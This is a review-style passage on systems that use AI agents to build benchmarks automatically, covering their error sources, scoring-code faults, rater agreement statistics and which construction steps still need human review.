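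The system packaged 196 of the items, and existing software tools could run 189 of these from start to finish. The researchers checked validity separately by inspecting 40 items by hand, and judged 37 of them valid. In two of the other three, an agent had written its own description of the problem instead of using the original report. In the third, the test concerned a different part of the program.

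Six of the 40 also had a faulty command for the overall verdict. For example, if a submission marked the test as "skipped", the command accepted it because no test had failed. The separate command for running the tests did report that none had run. A designer who added such a submission to each item as a control would find the fault quickly.

The researchers also gave the same four specifications to Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Only 10 of its 200 items met all the criteria. Codex was much cheaper per item, at $0.07, but cost $1.40 per item that met all the criteria, compared with about $0.87 for BenchMeUp. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Codex ran on an inexpensive DeepSeek model throughout, while BenchMeUp used that model only for construction and the much stronger Claude Opus 5 for planning and searching. Still, only 30 of the 91 Codex items that contained all the necessary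 files could be built, a problem that rerunning everything in a fresh container solves.

### Cheap questions that stand in for expensive tests

Running an agentic benchmark can take many hours per task and cost tens of thousands of dollars. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build a cheap substitute, a short set of questions that ranks models in the same order as the original.

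The building agent receives the scores and transcripts of seven models on an expensive benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1. It has 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a verifier. During this time, it can put its questions to the seven models, compare the resulting order with the real one, and revise. After it submits, the framework collects new answers from the seven models and from three others that the agent was not allowed to query. The main measure is

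$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs of models placed in the same order}}{\text{pairs with different scores on the expensive benchmark}}$$

Five agents each built a substitute for each of the two benchmarks, and the ten results range from 0.41 to 0.69. Half are below 0.5, which is about what guessing would give. The best result came from Claude Opus 4.7's substitute for Terminal-Bench, which ordered 31 of 45 pairs correctly. Each agent had only one run per benchmark, so the ranking of the agents could easily change.

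A substitute benchmark can get scores roughly right and still rank models in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute for SWE-bench Verified missed the real scores by only three percentage points on average, yet it ordered just 43% of the model pairs correctly. The models score so close together that small errors can reverse their order.

This agent apparently fitted its questions to chance features of one set of answers. While building the benchmark, it found nine tasks whose results matched the known scores and added 31 on which, it reported, the seven models did equally well. Pairwise accuracy for those seven models was 0.90 on the answers the agent had saved, but 0.55 on new answers from the same models and 0.32 for pairs involving a new model.

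The scoring code was often poor too. GPT-5.4's substitute for Terminal-Bench includes a sensible question about merging overlapping intervals, with a reference answer. But its verifier had scoring rules for only some of the tasks, not including this one, so it gave every non-empty answer 0.1. In another of GPT-5.4's attempts, the verifier gave high scores to answers that contained the right keywords and a function that did nothing. Claude Opus 4.7's verifier for SWE-bench Verified stored verdicts by task and model name, so it could apply an old verdict to a new answer. Zhu and colleagues checked that each verifier ran and that its scores varied, but these checks can't detect such faults.

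Building a substitute took from about four and a half hours to the full 16. Running the substitute could later save people a lot of time, but the team has only estimated how much. A faster test would be of little use if it often ranked models in the wrong order.

### Turning a rulebook into test cases

Many jobs consist largely of following written procedures. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds tests for such work from a manual and a description of the tools an agent can use. For the court clerks, these could be the filing rules and a description of the case database. MANTRA tests the steps an agent takes as well as the final result, so it can detect when an agent reaches the right outcome but skips a required safety check.

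The system divides the manual into passages and records which ones refer to each other. It then selects a group of related passages, favouring parts it has not yet used much. A language model writes a situation to which these passages apply, along with a list of checks. A check can require an action, forbid one, or require two actions in a particular order.

The model might get the checks wrong, so MANTRA has it write a second account of the same passages. This is a formal description of when each tool may be used and what changes afterwards. Z3, a program that solves logic problems, then looks for disagreements between the two. If $C$ is the set of checks and $W$ is the formal description, it searches for a sequence of actions $\tau$ that fits one of these patterns:

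$$\tau \text{ satisfies } C \text{ but violates } W$$

$$\tau \text{ satisfies } W \text{ and every check except } c$$

Suppose an office manual requires employees to look in an old purchasing portal before they order a new monitor. If the checks require only that the monitor is ordered, Z3 will find a sequence that places the order without looking in the portal. This fits the first pattern and suggests that a check is missing. The second pattern suggests that check $c$ is stricter than the manual. A language model decides which of the two accounts to correct, and the search starts again. If the accounts still conflict after a set number of rounds, the case goes to a person.

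Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate 703 test cases from six manuals, and 297 passed the automatic checks. The team inspected all 297 and removed 12, mostly for technical problems such as a check that required one exact wording. That left 285 cases, 41% of the original number. The team excluded the unresolved cases instead of repairing them by hand.

GPT-5.4 wrote both accounts, so if it misread a rule the same way twice, the solver would have found no disagreement. The team saw no such case among the 297, but a reviewer can easily miss a mistake in a clearly written account. The search also covers only sequences of up to 16 actions.

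The benchmark may also cover a manual unevenly. The share of cases that survived ranged from 71% for an airline's rules to 26% for a cabin safety manual, which was by far the longest and came with 148 tools. If complicated rules are harder to formalise, cases that test them will tend to drop out, even though the system deliberately selects neglected passages. A user should compare the surviving cases with the manual before claiming that the benchmark covers it.

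### Exams for work tasks

del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, start from O\*NET, so their method connects directly with the maps of untested work. They took the 2,058 core tasks of 123 occupations in business and finance, management, and computing and mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools that an exam on each task would need. The researchers kept only tasks that a model could do remotely with text and data alone, which left 149, or 7%.

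For each task, a model writes the exam in six steps, producing an overview, instructions, materials such as invented accounts, the required answer format, an answer key and a program that grades the answers. The same model then checks that the exam makes sense, that it doesn't refer to missing images or invented websites, and that the answer key gets full marks from the grading program.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for only 16%. Each model judged its own exams, and o3 rejected most of its own as making no sense. The researchers read several of the rejected exams and agreed. In one, a programmer was supposed to correct a faulty program, but the answer form only recorded whether the tests had passed. Some of the difference could come from o3 reviewing more strictly rather than writing worse exams, in which case the exams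 the other two models accepted may contain more faults.

The researchers gave the exams to 13 models, all now old. The best had median scores between 70% and 80%, and models from 2025 did much better than those from 2024. The scores themselves mean little because they depend so heavily on which model wrote the exam. All three exam-writing models produced a valid exam for 13 of the tasks. On these tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72% on Gemini's exams, 54% on its own and 26% on o3's. The researchers found only limited evidence that models did better on their own exams. The clearest case was o3, which scored 43% on its own exams, while the other two scored 26% and 21% on them.

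del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler conclude that models struggled with calculations and data. Their list of hard and easy tasks leaves room for another explanation. For online merchants, the average score was 13% on calculating revenue, sales and expenses but 81% on calculating subtotals, taxes and shipping costs. The arithmetic is similar, so a wrong answer key or unclear instructions could explain much of the gap. The check on the answer key would miss this, because it shows only that the key and the grading program agree. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has compared the exams with human performance, and they suggest having experts examine a sample.

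### Where the correct answers come from

| System | Source of the correct answer | Errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| BenchHarness | A model, using existing labels and web sources as facts | Wrong labels in the old data, and mistakes that the writing and reviewing steps share |
| BenchMeUp | Running code with developers' fixes and tests | Tests that are too strict, too lax or about a different problem |
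| EvalBuilder | The building agent, which also writes the scoring code | Faulty scoring, and questions that rank models correctly for the wrong reasons |
| MANTRA | Checks that a solver has compared with a formal description | The same misreading in both accounts |
| Self-building benchmarks | The model that wrote the exam | Any wrong answer that the grading program also accepts |

Running code is the most consistent check, because whether a test passes doesn't depend on a model's judgment. But the result can still be wrong if the test itself has a mistake. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified would have given the same wrong result in every fresh container.

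A solver is good at finding contradictions between accounts, but it can't check either account against the manual. Existing labels add human knowledge from outside the system, though BenchHarness loses some of this benefit when it writes a question whose answer goes well beyond the label. The expensive benchmark's scores provide an outside check on EvalBuilder, but a substitute that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce their faults.

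The best remedy is to add a source of answers that the builder didn't use. For a clerk benchmark built with MANTRA, two clerks could work through 50 of the situations without seeing the checks. If a clerk's actions failed a check, either the clerk made a mistake or the check is wrong. Even if none of the 50 situations had a wrong check, up to about 6% of all the situations still could, so a benchmark that informs important decisions would need a larger sample.

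### Starting from a coverage gap

None of the five systems compares existing benchmarks with a reference list to decide what to build. They differ in how easily someone who has already found a gap can give it to the system as input.

Self-building benchmarks take a gap as input most directly, because the user can enter an untested O\*NET task as written. BenchHarness accepts any ability the user can describe, provided its tools can adapt a suitable existing dataset. BenchMeUp accepts gaps in software testing, and its specification can exclude projects that an older benchmark uses. The user chooses the gap in all three systems.

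The user chooses a manual for MANTRA, which then looks for neglected passages in it. EvalBuilder needs an existing benchmark to imitate, so it can't fill a gap in what people test. It could only make a known test cheap enough to run more often. Bloom is an alternative when the gap is in testing behaviour rather than ability.

These systems could also make the present imbalance worse. Their filters select for work that is easy to describe and check, which Wang and colleagues suspected human designers also prefer. BenchMeUp needs code that runs, MANTRA drops rules that it can't reconcile, and the exam method excluded 93% of the work tasks in its three occupational families. If researchers run these systems wherever they work best, they will get thousands of new items on coding, written rules and spreadsheets, but still have very few on negotiation or supervising staff.

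## How good automatically built benchmarks are

Developers of benchmark builders usually measure quality in their own ways, so it is hard to tell from their results which models write good tests. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same design task and checked all their output by the same procedure.

### Models that write tests for each other

The team started from four existing benchmarks, on computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's minds. For each benchmark, software produced a "domain card" listing the topics, typical terms and rules about language and images. A designer model then wrote new items from the card, with quotas for topics, formats, five levels of difficulty and deliberately tricky questions. The system requested more items when there were too few to meet a quota. Some subjects had English and Chinese versions,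 or versions with and without images, for nine variants in total.

Ten models then answered the items. A program scored the answers by matching letters, numbers or formulas where it could, and an LLM judge graded the rest (about 22%). Automatic checks, including a second judge that looked for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, removed 1,776 of the 16,669 items and left 14,893.

The result is a grid with a row for each answering model $a$ and a column for each designer $g$. Each cell is the model's average score on that designer's remaining items, $I_g$:

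$$M_{a,g} = \frac{1}{|I_g|}\sum_{i \in I_g} z_{a,i}$$

Here $z_{a,i}$ is the model's score on item $i$, from 0 to 1. The team also measured each item's discrimination as the correlation between success on the item and the score on the designer's other items. A negative value means that weaker models tended to do better on the item.

| Designer | Items removed | Average discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Average share correct |
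|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 81% |

GPT-5 mini was clearly the best designer. Zheng and colleagues report that designers that wrote more faulty items tended to write less discriminating ones (a correlation of −0.62), and suggest that many suites look hard only because their items are ambiguous or wrong. That may be true, but the correlation is based on only the six rows above, and it shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. The item counts published with this ranking add up to only 5,137, so the ranking may not include all the items the team kept.

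The ranking changes a lot between subjects. Qwen3-Next came last overall but wrote the most discriminating Chinese-language computer science items (0.434). The checks removed 6.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's English computer science items and 23.9% of its Chinese ones. Anyone choosing a model to build a benchmark should therefore try it on the benchmark's subject.

The rank correlation between how well models answer questions and how well they write them was 0.37, which the team takes as a sign that designing tests is a distinct ability. But that value is consistent with a comparison of six models. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9, which is too wide a range to settle whether the two abilities are distinct.

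The designers in the table are small or older models, so their error rates are weak evidence of how many errors the best current models would make. Their items were also easy, since the answering models got more than 80% of them right.

### Whether designers favour their own family

A model might score higher on items written by a model from the same company. Zheng and colleagues found that this effect was usually modest across all the variants. For computer science in English, they added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast to both write and answer items. GPT models did 2.6 percentage points better on items from their own family than on other items, and most other families gained less than two points. Qwen models did 3.1 points worse on their own family's items, and Claude did 9.1 points worse.

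The team points out that these differences reflect both favouritism and the difficulty of the items. Its tables allow a rough correction for difficulty. The whole panel scored about four points lower on Qwen's items than on the other designers' items, so Qwen models did about a point better on them than their difficulty would suggest. Claude's items were about three points harder for the whole panel, which explains a third of Claude's gap. The rest of that gap is based on only 243 answers and could be partly chance.

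A small average effect is reassuring when the ranked models' scores are far apart, but less so when a builder's own model scores within two or three points of its competitors.

### Why 97.3% agreement can be weak

Zheng and colleagues checked the automatic filters by having two people independently review a sample of 150 items. Both people completely labeled 146 items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five of these (3.4%). They agreed on whether an item had a fatal flaw in 97.3% of cases, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32.

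Both figures can be right because fatal flaws are rare. Together they imply that both raters flagged the same single item, only one rater flagged each of the other four, and neither flagged the remaining 141. Alpha compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{0.0274}{0.0404} \approx 0.32$$

The raters disagreed on 4 of 146 items (2.74%). Scattering their six fatal-flaw flags at random over the 292 ratings would have produced disagreement on about 4.04% of items, or 96% agreement. The raters agreed that most items were fine, but when one saw a fatal flaw, the other usually didn't.

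The flaw rate is therefore uncertain. It is 3.4% counting every item that at least one rater flagged, and 0.7% counting only those both flagged. Under the first rule, the sample is small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. The team also chose the sample to include items of different quality, so the sample's flaw rate may differ from that of the items the team kept.

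The raters agreed even less about details. On a five-point scale for ambiguity, alpha was −0.88, meaning they disagreed far more than chance would predict. The team thinks the raters used the scale differently. The audit also can't show whether the automatic checks removed the right items. For example, the raters found no fatal flaws in the 22 items from Doubao, although the checks had removed 12.6% of its output.

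### What human direction changed

BenchBench gave its designers a subject and a format. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how well an agent can do the whole job, including the choice of what to measure. Their system, AutoBenchmark, has an agent build tests for "autoresearch" agents, which carry out AI research from start to finish. It repeats three stages:

1. **Proposal.** The agent decides what to measure, gathers sources, and builds ten tasks with environments, reference solutions and grading criteria. The reference solutions must score at least 0.9 before the process continues.
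2. **Solving.** Other agents attempt the tasks, and an LLM judge grades their answers against the agent's criteria.
3. **Review.** LLM judges assess the benchmark's construct validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and give an overall verdict.

After each round, the agent revises the hardest version that has passed all five criteria. The review is essential because an agent rewarded only for difficulty could make its tasks impossible.

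Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 built the benchmarks over ten rounds with four levels of human involvement:

- **None.** The agent chose the subject itself.
- **A brief idea.** A person described the aim in one sentence.
- **Detailed direction.** A person wrote a full specification and selected the sources.
- **Detailed direction and advice.** A person also looked at results during the process and told the agent what to change.

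The table shows how two models not used in the building process scored on the selected versions. In Rebuttal Bench, a model judges whether authors' replies resolve a reviewer's criticism of their paper. In Graveyard Bench, a model proposes a research idea and loses credit if others have already shown that the idea does not work.

| Benchmark and human input | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Claude Opus 5 |
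|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no input | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, brief idea | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed direction | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, brief idea | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed direction | 52 | 84.4 |

Detailed direction made the benchmarks much harder for Nemotron, while a one-sentence idea made little difference. Opus 5's score on Graveyard Bench dropped by only 6.3 points, which is less than one task out of ten, and each model attempted each task only once. The comparison with no input is especially weak because it relies on a single run on a different subject. Detailed direction also combined a specification with selected sources, so we can't tell which mattered more.

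Advice during the process helped with a third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, where a model has to repair faults that make AI training worse without causing an error message. Muse Spark was still scoring above 92 after five rounds. Li and colleagues then continued the process twice from the same point, once with advice and once without. The advice was to use jobs that take several hours, build the environment from complete files instead of excerpts, and test whether a repair changes the program's faulty behaviour. None of it changed what the benchmark was supposed to measure. On the best version built with this advice, Muse Spark scored 64.2 and Nemotron scored 48.8. On the best version built without it, they scored 88.1 and 83.8.

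The LLM judges also found faults that the scores alone would not have revealed. Some evidence files contained notes that gave away the answers, so from the scores the tasks would have looked merely easy. In another case, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a website's home page. On Rebuttal Bench, the judges rejected the hardest version built in the first five rounds because it failed the feasibility criterion.

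But these judges were also Muse Spark, so the same model built each benchmark and judged whether it passed. The scores are good evidence that people helped the agent make harder benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the benchmarks measured the intended abilities better. A stronger test would have specialists compare the accepted benchmarks without knowing how much human direction each had received.

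### How much survives human review

SkillGenBench tests whether a model can read code or documents and write a "skill", a reusable set of instructions that helps an agent do a task. To build it, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*) had people inspect 678 automatically generated candidate tasks and kept only 187 (27.6%).

The automatic process already included two checks on difficulty. It sent a task back for revision if a strong model passed at least 20% of the time without the source material, or at least 50% with it. It then wrote and refined a reference skill and sent the task back if an agent still failed when using it.

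The human reviewers kept a task only if it was moderately difficult, stated its inputs and outputs clearly, and had a result that a program or a defined measure could score. Its tests also had to cover both ordinary and unusual cases without leaking answers or rejecting valid solutions. Of the 72.4% of tasks that failed, reviewers returned the repairable ones for revision and discarded the rest.

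Reviewers rejected 72.4% of SkillGenBench's tasks and found fatal flaws in 3.4% of BenchBench's sample. These rates can't be used to compare the quality of the two processes, because reviewers can reject a task that has no fatal flaw, such as one that is too easy or whose tests miss an unusual case. Suppose reviewers examine 100 tasks and find that 3 have wrong answers, 35 are too easy, 20 have incomplete tests and 15 are unclear, with no overlap. They would keep 27, even if only 3 had fatal flaws. Many BenchBench items would probably fail a requirement for moderate difficulty, since models usually answered them correctly. SkillGenBench's tasks also need working environments and tests, so they can fail in more ways than a multiple-choice question.

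*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) shows which mistakes an agent makes when it has a finished benchmark to copy. To run many published creativity benchmarks in one system, the team had an agent read each paper, load its data, and write the code to present and score the items. The team began with 327 candidates, produced 159 runnable versions and released 78. It excluded some of the others because of their scope or methods and postponed the rest, so the share released isn't the agent's error rate.

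The team reviewed 155 completed attempts as they stood before human checking. The most common problem was that the agent invented a scoring rule when the paper did not define one precisely. The next most common was missing settings for an LLM judge, and the agent also paraphrased prompts it should have copied exactly. Less often, it reversed the direction of a task or turned an image benchmark into a text-only one. In response, the team required the agent to cite a file or a section of the paper for every scoring function, and four people checked the results.

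Some scoring errors are hard to notice. Of the 35 programs that read LLM judges' replies, 23 had a fault that could make them score an unreadable reply as zero or use an unrelated number as the score. The fault affected only 0.32% of ratings, but an unreadable reply and a bad answer would have looked the same in the results.

### What a metric can be checked against

*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026), a review of tests for robots, self-driving cars and simulated agents, gives a reason why scoring rules are especially hard to automate. Designers can check a benchmark's content against something outside it, for example by comparing a 3D scan with the real room, replaying a robot's recorded movements in a simulator, or having people audit a label.

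Designers also have to decide what counts as success, how much credit to give for partial success, and which items to keep hidden. They can't check these decisions against a real room, as they can with a simulated one. Lai and colleagues say that the evidence for a metric is always indirect, such as agreement with human ratings or stable scores when someone rewrites the scoring program. Automation can make scoring faster and more consistent, but that doesn't show that the score reflects the intended ability. For instance, a program could reliably record whether a robot finished rearranging a room, but the success rate would not distinguish a robot that failed at the second step from one that failed at the twentieth.

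The errors in AGC-Bench fit this argument well. The agent could check its scoring rule against the original paper, and it invented rules most often where the paper was vague. Requiring a citation helps only because somebody has already chosen the metric, and an agent that builds a new benchmark has no paper to cite for its metric.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a metric written by a model can be badly wrong. They removed a section from good academic papers and had models write a replacement. When a model also wrote the grading criteria, the judges scored the model's section higher than the expert's every time. The criteria rewarded sections that repeated material from the whole paper and penalised the experts' sections for leaving out unnecessary details.

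The team then revised the instructions for writing criteria, using examples in which the expert's section was supposed to beat the model's. On papers not used in the revision, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The human sections served as an external standard for the metric only because the team had decided that they were better. In a small blind test on their own papers, team members preferred sections from a model trained with the new criteria to the original model's by 16 to 2. This result is useful indirect evidence of the kind that Lai and colleagues describe.

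Their distinction between content and metrics is less sharp in practice. Control submissions can expose many scoring faults directly. Much of the human input to AutoBenchmark also improved the content, through better sources, longer jobs and complete files, and most of SkillGenBench's conditions concern the tasks and tests. The argument holds best for the choice of what to reward. BenchBench's discrimination figures can't show whether that choice is right, because items can discriminate well while measuring the wrong ability.

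Lai and colleagues add two problems that grow with automation. First, if the same kind of model writes and takes a test, a high score may partly reflect familiarity with how such models write. Second, scores are already hard to compare across versions of a benchmark, and this becomes a constant problem if a system keeps replacing items as models improve. Keeping a fixed set of items alongside the new ones would make comparison easier.

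### Which steps still need a person

Models can already do much of the work of drafting and running benchmarks, but people need to keep control of the decisions that determine what a score means.

| Step | What to automate now | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ability | Suggesting candidates | Decide what to measure and why it matters |
| Selecting sources | Searching and saving copies | Choose the sources and confirm that they are the right ones |
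| Writing items | Drafting, filling quotas and making variations | Give detailed instructions and read early examples |
| Building environments | Writing code, running it and repairing crashes | Check that the task resembles the real work |
| Scoring | Writing the program and testing it on known answers | Decide what deserves credit and approve the rule |
| Filtering | Finding leaks, duplicates and items that are too easy | Check samples of both the kept and the rejected items |
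| Final approval | Collecting the evidence | Accept, repair or reject the benchmark |

The evidence for automation is strongest where a program can confirm the result, for example by checking that a reference solution runs. LLM judges can help find suspicious items, but none of these studies shows that they can replace the final human check. People may only need to check a sample of short questions, but SkillGenBench's low acceptance rate suggests that they should inspect every task when each one has its own environment and tests.

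For the benchmark on court filings, the clerks' time would be best spent at the start, explaining the work, choosing realistic documents and deciding which mistakes matter most. If they saw only the finished items, they could remove bad ones but might discover too late that the whole benchmark rewarded the wrong thing. The two clerks who check the items should also discuss every item that only one of them rejects, because BenchBench's raters rarely flagged the same item.
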